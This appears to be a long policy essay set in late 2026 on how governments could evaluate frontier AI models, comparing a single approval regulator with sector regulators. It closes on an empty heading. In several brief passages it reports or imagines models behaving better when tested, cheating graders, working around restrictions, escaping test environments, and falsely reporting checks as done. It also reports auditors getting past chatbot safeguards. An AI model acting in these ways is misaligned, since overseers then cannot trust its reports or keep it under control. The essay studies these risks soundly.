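# Designing a government body that can judge the safety of frontier AI models

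## What it takes to judge a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and a single model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer with little supervision. Laws often define the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and 10^26 is a common threshold. Compute is easy to measure, but Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the question in 2023, doubted that it would be enough on its own for long, because new methods may need less of it and companies would have a reason to stay just under any threshold.

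Governments worry about what people could do with the strongest models, and about what the models might do unasked. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if someone used or released it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The paper said that the models of 2023 did not yet seem to have such abilities at a severe level. That judgement is now out of date, because in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities strong enough to prompt a presidential order in June, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress).

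An overseer here means any body whose job is to judge whether a frontier model is safe, whether or not it has legal power to act on its judgement. Several kinds of body could do this job, but each would start out knowing less about the model than the company that built it (economists call this information asymmetry).

### The steps of one evaluation

If a company gives an overseer thirty days' notice before releasing a new model, the overseer has to complete a whole programme of evaluations in that time. An evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do.

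To judge a frontier model, a government body first needs access to it. The most basic access is what a paying customer gets, a chat window. Deeper access might include a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, the right to retrain the model, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the records of how the company trained it. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at NIST, the federal standards institute.

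Then the overseer chooses its tests. For hacking, it might build a practice network with known flaws and count how many the model exploits. For biology, it might give laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model's help and one without, and compare how far they get. Nobody can test for everything, so the choice of tests limits what the verdict can cover. The benchmark the US government set up under the June order measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below its threshold and still greatly help someone culture a pathogen.

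A model's first answer is a poor guide to its full ability, and drawing the rest out (evaluators call this elicitation) takes skill and patience. A model usually does better with software tools, better instructions, more time and more tries. If it breaks into a system on 5 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. An overseer who ran each test once would report the 5 percent figure, but an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked cares about the 64 percent. Outsiders may also find ways to get more from a model after its release, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when important new information appears.

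The overseer then has to interpret the scores by comparing them with what people can already do. If a model solves 60 percent of the hacking exercises, for example, the overseer has to judge whether that gives a criminal anything that existing tools do not. It also has to decide how much risk is unacceptable. In the US arrangement, the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch errors.

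A capable model may still be tolerable if its safeguards hold. These include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who is using the model. Auditors test safeguards by trying to get past them. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that when auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, tried this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the safeguards failed to stop them from developing detailed plans for attacks. An overseer would also want to know how much effort a real attacker would need, and whether the plans went beyond what a library offers. Most of this testing loses its value if the company intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and the company cannot recall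 the weights.

At the end of the month, the overseer either advises on the release or decides it. Anderljung and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from unrestricted release, through release with added safeguards, to no release. In a recent case between these extremes, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request. The government reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July. If the overseer has not finished, the law determines whether the company can release the model. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell its product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of required tests, so an unfinished evaluation delays the release. Without such a rule, the company can release the model anyway.

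### Testing for capabilities and testing for alignment

A successful demonstration proves that a model has a capability. A model that breaks into a realistic practice network, for example, can break into networks of that kind. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, but more effort and better elicitation strengthen that evidence.

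An alignment failure is a model pursuing aims or using methods its developer did not intend, for example deceiving its overseers or exceeding its authorised task. Judging this risk requires knowing what the model tends to do, which depends on circumstances and may be visible only rarely. If a model exceeds its task once in every 10,000 jobs, an overseer who runs 1,000 test jobs has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a company that runs a million jobs a day should expect about a hundred failures daily. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent.

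Even that figure holds only if the test jobs resemble the real ones, which is probably the weaker assumption. Models can often tell an artificial test from real work, and may behave better in the test. Some situations that matter, such as an AI agent having broad access to its developer's computers, arise only inside the company.

The best evidence may therefore lie outside pre-release tests. Training records can show that a model learned to cheat on the tasks that graded it, and logs of internal use can show an agent working around a restriction. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and got into government systems. They listed weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in British oversight. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit to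 giving evaluators access to unreleased internal models.

Some questions, such as whether a model will deceive people, involve both its capabilities and its alignment. An overseer can test how well a model deceives by instructing it to do so. But a model that lies well on instruction may never lie unprompted, and finding out whether it does requires evidence about its alignment. An overseer who sees only the finished model, for a few weeks before release, can judge its capabilities much better than its alignment.

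### Five gaps between overseer and company

The common claim that companies outmatch governments on AI covers five separate shortfalls, and fixing one may not help with the others.

One requirement for judging a frontier model is skilled staff. A specialist who can design a good hacking test can usually earn more at the company whose model needs testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical talent into government.

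The body also needs access, because even excellent staff can judge only what a company lets them see. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so a company that disliked the institute's last report could withhold its next model.

Computing power limits how thoroughly an overseer can test. Running a model as an agent for hours, thousands of times, takes a lot of hardware. The developer already has enough, because training the model required more. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* pointed to Isambard-AI, a new public supercomputer. A single machine for national research is useful, but it is small compared with a frontier developer's data centres.

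The company also has more time, because its staff work with a model through months of training and internal use, while the overseer sees it near the end of that period. An earlier draft of the June order gave the US government 90 days for voluntary review, and the signed version cut this to 30, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Finally, a government body needs legal power. If UK AISI concludes that a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, nothing in British law obliges the developer to delay the model, as the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed. Parliament could change that with a statute, but a statute alone would not supply the specialists or the computers.

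### The limits of measurement

An overseer who closed all five gaps would still give uncertain verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues write that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment", and they name several faults. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, no longer separate strong models from stronger ones once most models score near the top. Evaluators often publish scores without margins of error, which can be wide. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 62 percent has a margin of roughly 7 points either way from chance alone, so a rival model that scores 66 percent may not be better. A certificate also describes a model as it was when tested, but companies keep changing the model and the tools around it.

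Toner and Fist had reached a similar view three years earlier. They found no agreed set of assessments that a law could require, and thought it was too early to write one into regulation. They suggested that developers should first report the tests they were already running, and that government should build its own expertise so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". People who have since worked on AI inside the NSA and NIST still describe the same gap in 2026.

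Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Evaluation is good at finding problems but far worse at certifying that none remain, which is what calling a model "safe" implies. An honest verdict would list the problems found, note what the evaluators could not examine, and state how confident they are. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and have an overseer certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at a single moment.

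### The forms an overseer can take

A single regulator is one body with the legal power to set requirements for frontier AI developers and to stop or restrict their models. It may use approval regulation, as medicines regulators do with new drugs, or let companies release first and step in afterwards.

In the sectoral model, existing regulators of medicine, finance, aviation and so on each oversee AI in their own field. The medicines regulator would judge an AI diagnostic tool and the financial regulator would judge an AI lending system, though both might run on the same frontier model.

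A technical institute is a unit inside a larger government department. It tests models and gives advice, but usually cannot compel companies to act. Examples include UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department.

The main alternative to these in 2026 is to put private bodies under government supervision, in one of two ways. The first is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The usual example is FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind to which developers would submit models up to thirty days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling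 in the United States. The second uses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. Each developer must hire one to check its safety measures.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a frontier model to pass a safety test. CAISI tests models before release by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and other leading companies joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second channel run largely by security agencies. The NSA uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share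 it with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*.

How voluntary this is remains disputed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name. Separately, six companies signed an accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external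 auditor*. The controls they promised include monitoring their models' alignment, so that half of the job of judging a model is left mostly to the companies and the auditors they pay.

Britain has a technical institute, UK AISI, but no frontier AI law. In October 2026 the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In July the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had merged the science and technology department, the institute's original home, with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The committee of MPs called in November for legal powers over model access and release. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory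 independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the common American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, and must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's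 approval to release a model.

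## The case for a single regulator with power to block a model

Supporters of a single regulator want one public body that can block a model before a company releases it, a power the European Commission lacks. Some would require every frontier model to be approved before release, while others would let a release go ahead unless the regulator intervened.

In the United States, the source of most current proposals, the argument usually starts from distrust of self-regulation. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media, and had failed. In the same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking the Senate for binding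 government safety standards and compulsory independent evaluations. The signatories cited a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

Distrust of the companies is not enough to justify a single regulator, because several bodies could share the work of judging models. A stronger reason is that good evaluators are scarce. Fifty evaluators at one agency could form separate teams for hacking, biology and alignment, but ten at each of five agencies would probably spend much of their time duplicating each other's work. A single regulator would also accumulate more knowledge of each developer. An official who had examined a developer's last four models would know which of its safety claims had held up after release, and could compare its methods with its rivals' methods, using records the developer never sees.

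With a single regulator, Congress would also know whom to question after a failure. Responsibility is now split among the NSA, CAISI and the officials who run export controls. If a model that all three had reviewed helped someone attack a hospital network, officials in each office could fairly say that stopping it was somebody else's job.

For judging a model, the most important argument is about who bears the burden of proof. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican co-sponsoring one of the bills described below, says developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Suppose the standard is that an AI agent must exceed its task less than once in 10,000 jobs. By the 3/n rule of thumb, showing this takes about 30,000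 realistic jobs without a failure. An approval rule shifts that testing from the overseer, which is short of time and computers, to the company, which has the computers and would then have a reason to hurry.

### How approval regulation works

Most people who propose approval regulation for AI have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The most careful study of the comparison is *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Carpenter is a political scientist who has written about the FDA for decades. The paper describes approval regulation as the power to require tests and to use the results to veto a further step, such as a sale.

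A company developing a drug first tests the molecule on animals, and must register it with the FDA as an investigational drug before trying it on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The company then submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, which officials use to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of harm, change the warnings on the label and take the drug off the market.

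Many other rules require tests or control who may enter a market, but Carpenter and Ezell think that combining the two changes how companies behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have wanted, so the company tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. Those experiments account for most of the system's cost. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company will need approval again soon and has good reason not to mislead the people who will read its next application.

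The same incentive should be strong for AI developers, who replace their best models every few months. But it depends on the company facing the same officials each time, which is an argument for a single regulator, though supporters seldom make it.

In an AI version, a developer might register a large training run and agree with the regulator on the tests the model will face. The developer would run the tests, let officials repeat some, and submit the results with its training records and a plan for safeguards. The regulator would then approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it. After release, the developer would report incidents and apply again if it changed the model substantially. The regulator could also withdraw a released model, but this requires a working off switch. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes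 a bill, announced in July, that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. No switch will help once a developer has published the weights, so the regulator would have to block such a model before release.

### Why approval suits drugs better than AI

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that people rarely notice, because in medicine they mostly hold. The product is a molecule, which stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The companies are well known, and there are few enough of them to watch. Regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for instance, has standard measurements and extensive statistics. Trials include enough patients for the usual statistical methods to apply. It is hard to run a clinical trial in secret, or to sell many unapproved drugs when insurers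 will not pay for them. Doctors, hospitals and courts do much of the enforcement.

The first difficulty with frontier AI is defining the product. A developer or a customer can retrain a model on new data, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change can alter what it can do. If the regulator treats every change as a new product, it will receive more applications than it can handle, but if it treats none that way, its approval will soon describe something nobody uses. The same problem makes it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another.

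The timing of approval is also a problem. A failed drug harms nobody on the shelf, but someone might steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or even before a large data centre begins operating. The concern is stronger now that agents have escaped from test environments before any release. A regulator that reviews models only at the point of sale would miss those cases.

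Carpenter and Ezell worry most about uncertainty. Sometimes a regulator can list the possible harms but cannot put probabilities on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. With AI, the list itself may be incomplete. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, resembles the stress tests that regulators apply to banks, and both tend to cover the disasters people have already imagined. The stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against adopting the most restrictive rule available just because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

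They also say the comparison with drugs fits poorly for risks that can spread. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm stops when they stop. A model that helps someone release a pathogen or write self-spreading malicious software harms people who never used it, and the damage continues after the regulator has withdrawn the model. Trials on users would not measure that kind of risk. I think the comparison is weakest here, but the same problem makes checking before release more valuable, since acting afterwards may achieve little.

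Even for drugs, enforcement is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. Close supervision also takes a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers have no comparable supervision, and a small or foreign laboratory might not report a new model. But large training runs need large data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power might notice them.

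Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval impossible. Policy or changes in the industry could later create the conditions that are missing now. They want governments to experiment and to learn from other AI rules and from better tests. They also take no position on whether approval is the best system even for medicines. Their argument is most useful as a list of questions a bill has to settle, above all what counts as a new model and when the developer must stop and seek approval.

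### Two bills from December 2026

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private, independent verification organisations would test the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block its release, which makes this approval regulation in the strict sense.

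The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is a discussion draft by Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Jacobs's office also promised civil penalties and described the bill as a floor that states could build on.

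The draft would let CAISI do more than judge finished models. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI now tests models on a voluntary basis, but under the draft it could tell a company to slow down.

SAFE looks like the better design for gathering evidence about alignment. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model do real work and perhaps read its training records and logs, none of which a short pre-release test covers. MONITOR has the firmer default because a model stays unreleased unless it is approved, whereas under SAFE the Secretary apparently has to decide to act.

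Both bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department instead of creating a standalone agency, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a less prescriptive rival. Politics may explain some of this. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the White House, in a framework from early 2026, told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Giving new powers to an existing department conflicts less with that instruction than founding an agency would.

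### ControlAI's commission and Anthropic's draft

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes an independent agency outside the Commerce Department in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The agency would be built from the institute that later became CAISI. Much as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the President would nominate commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties. Fees from AI companies would help fund the agency.

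The agency would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need another, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third, with automatic approval for applications close to existing ones. The agency would also enforce bans, including on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

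The data-centre threshold is low. A facility exactly at the limit would need a little over three years (10^8 seconds) to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold, so many universities and ordinary businesses would need a licence. The application licence would apply to far more people, so the agency could spend most of its effort on products that pose no catastrophic risk.

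ControlAI concedes in a footnote that the body could stay in Commerce or move to another department such as Energy. It advises against placing the body in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The June order gave a central role to the NSA, which is one of those agencies.

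Anthropic has its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which draws on how regulators test aircraft. It has promoted the framework to lawmakers since June 2026, and a draft bill based on it leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would be registered with the Commerce Department, could be paid by developers, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), Commerce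 would then have to ask a judge to block the release.

This reverses the burden of proof. Officials would have to show that a model is dangerous and that the danger is imminent, and imminence is hard to prove for biological threats. A model that cut the time needed to make a weapon from five years to one would be alarming, yet a judge might reasonably doubt that an attack was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Neely gave Anthropic some credit, since a court-enforceable test is worth more than voluntary principles, but noted that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". By 20 October it had said it would revise the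 bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Objections and replies

Libertarian critics, including the Cato Institute, object that a licensing body would apply arbitrary standards and gain power over speech. A language model produces text, and an official who can refuse a model for being dangerous might refuse one for its politics. American courts are wary of such powers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films and held that a censor must carry the burden of proof and go promptly to court. Approval regulation instead places the burden of proof on the company. The question is unsettled, but judges may well not treat a model's ability to break into computers as speech.

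The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss while evaluators lack agreed methods, but the present arrangement, with its classified benchmark, is hardly less arbitrary. A statute could at least list the permitted grounds for refusal and let companies appeal. Anthropic's draft contains a usable list, which Congress could adopt without the requirement that harm be imminent. Some libertarians would prefer to rely on lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell reply that requiring approval does not rule out either, since many industries already use all three.

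A more practical problem is that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest flaw. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The sponsors respond that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but this helps only if someone in government can already recognise the emergency.

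Even 18 months may be optimistic. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute was commenting on a different plan, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. That requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Under an approval rule, the company would instead have to wait when the staff fell behind, and the regulator would be under heavy pressure to approve models it had barely examined.

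Finally, approval may protect the companies that already lead. A firm with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department, but a start-up often can't, so Schiff's remark that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation" will not reassure everyone. Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt small firms, and that the cost of training a frontier model already keeps most of them out. That reply is fair for MONITOR and SAFE if they stay confined to the most advanced models, but it is weak for ControlAI's licences. However, Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, and the cost of seeking approval would help keep the number low.

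## The case for relying on existing sector regulators

Supporters of sectoral regulation argue that a licensing agency would focus on the wrong thing, the AI model itself, when the harm depends on how people use it. Suppose a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong. A company that drafts marketing copy with it can tolerate that error rate. A hospital that checks 5,000 prescriptions a day with it would get about five wrong every day, and one of those errors might kill a patient. An official who judged the model alone would have to choose one acceptable error rate for both uses, while a medicines regulator could set a strict limit for prescriptions without restricting marketing copy.

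Existing regulators understand how things fail in their own fields, and they can already inspect, fine and withdraw licences, so they could start without waiting for a new statute. These powers seem to matter even when a regulator only gives advice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 recommendations issued by bodies with the power to enforce them, 15 of which came from four documents written by financial authorities. None of the four documents was a law, but a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at their next meeting, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks losing its licence.

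A new body might also hire its staff from existing regulators. If a medicines regulator has eight people who understand machine learning and a new AI agency hires five of them, oversight of hospitals gets worse just as hospitals are adopting the technology.

The case for relying on sector regulators is stronger outside the United States and China. British regulators have little power over a developer in California, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged, but they have a great deal of power over a hospital in Leeds.

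### A hospital, a bank and a power grid

Imagine that a British hospital, a bank and an electricity network all use the same frontier model.

The hospital uses a software company's tool, built on the model, that reads scans and suggests diagnoses. The company sells the tool for a medical purpose, so it counts as a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can ask for clinical evidence and take it off the market. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, would want to know whether staff can tell when to overrule the tool. If a doctor types a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot instead, the MHRA has no medical device to examine, and responsibility falls on the doctor and the hospital.

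If a bank uses an AI model to answer complaints and flag fraud, the Financial Conduct Authority would look at whether the bank treats customers fairly, and the Prudential Regulation Authority at whether it could keep running if the model failed. The bank remains responsible even though another company built the model. Financial regulation is ahead of AI law on operational failures. Some financial regulators already make firms set limits on the disruption they will tolerate and look for common causes behind separate incidents. Schwab and colleagues found neither requirement in any of the AI rules they studied.

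Ofgem, the energy regulator, shares responsibility for the grid's cyber security with the energy department. If an AI agent schedules maintenance on the grid, the two bodies could press the operator to have a person approve any command that might cut off customers, and they could investigate if something went wrong.

Suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version more often skips checks and reports that it has done them. The scan reader misses a few tumours, the bank clears some fraudulent payments, and the maintenance agent signs off a faulty transformer. Each regulator might handle its own case well without learning that all three had the same cause. Schwab and colleagues found that every incident-reporting duty in their sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls. No jurisdiction had given any body the job of combining the reports.

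It may also be unclear who should fix the fault. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. The hospital depends on the toolmaker for information, and the toolmaker depends on the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring developers to disclose information is enough to solve it.

### An American plan from 2023

The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), argued that the United States should govern AI by sector. It appeared five months before Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Existing agencies would decide which uses of AI in their fields were "high consequence" and regulate those. SCSP also proposed a new central authority, with three options for where to put it, to keep the agencies' definitions consistent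 and send each AI tool to the right agency for review.

A standalone agency would keep expertise and institutional memory in one place and could look across sectors. It would also cost the most and take the longest to set up. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) worried most that it would take decisions away from the people who understood each sector. The new agency and an existing one might both review the same tool, or the second might simply rubber-stamp the first one's work. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a one-page draft of the memo, adds that a new agency could struggle to attract and keep qualified staff. But the draft also says a standalone agency would catch problems that fall between the remits of existing agencies. Missing such problems is the main weakness of the sectoral model.

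An office inside an existing body, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission, would be cheaper and could use its host's powers. But the host's older priorities might shape its work, and other agencies might not trust it to be neutral. A White House unit would be more neutral, but it could not regulate anything itself. It would have to leave decisions to the sector agencies, and it could not make independent agencies follow its guidance.

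These trade-offs still apply, but SCSP was writing about AI tools that a company submits for review, each with a fairly definite use. That system works well for a tool that reads medical scans, but not for a general-purpose model that can also write software and break into networks. By 2026, most of the worry was about general-purpose models.

### Britain since the 2023 white paper

The British government adopted the sectoral model in a white paper in March 2023. The paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people can challenge a decision and have it put right). Existing regulators would apply the principles using their current powers. On fairness, for example, a financial regulator might look at lending and an equality regulator at hiring. A central function inside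 government would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps and support the regulators. Ministers chose not to give the principles legal force at first.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed the approach but called the £10 million set aside for regulators "clearly insufficient", Tech Monitor reported. Split equally among ten regulators, that sum would pay for about ten specialists each at £100,000 for one year, with nothing left for computing. The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the hands-off approach fell short, according to Computer Weekly. A House of Lords inquiry the same year called for faster funding of the central support teams and for investigatory and sanctioning powers for some regulators, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The call for these powers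 weakens the claim that existing regulators already have the powers they need.

In June 2026 a member of the Lords was still urging ministers to put the principles into statute, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research body, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Schwab and colleagues found 44 existing British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, more than in any other jurisdiction except Australia and the EU. Only 12 were binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of the 12 placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The study did not measure regulators' staff or budgets, and there is little public evidence on whether their capacity has caught up since 2024.

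The government's main legislative effort in late 2026, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would extend the sectoral model. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it would bring data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and designated "critical suppliers" under direct cyber regulation and strengthen regulators' enforcement powers. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would explore using the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses, which few AI rules anywhere cover.

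Ministers tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a modest measure to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation. Smith's article for the opinion site UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, Britain is putting some of the powers of a single regulator into a cyber law for essential services. The later regulations will probably settle how far the clause reaches. The Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber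 notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A general AI law looks further off. In October ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By December they had decided to seek common international safeguards first, using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). The business secretary rejected mandatory testing after a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). For now, nearly all of Britain's legal power over AI applies to the organisations that use it.

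### What twenty jurisdictions have built

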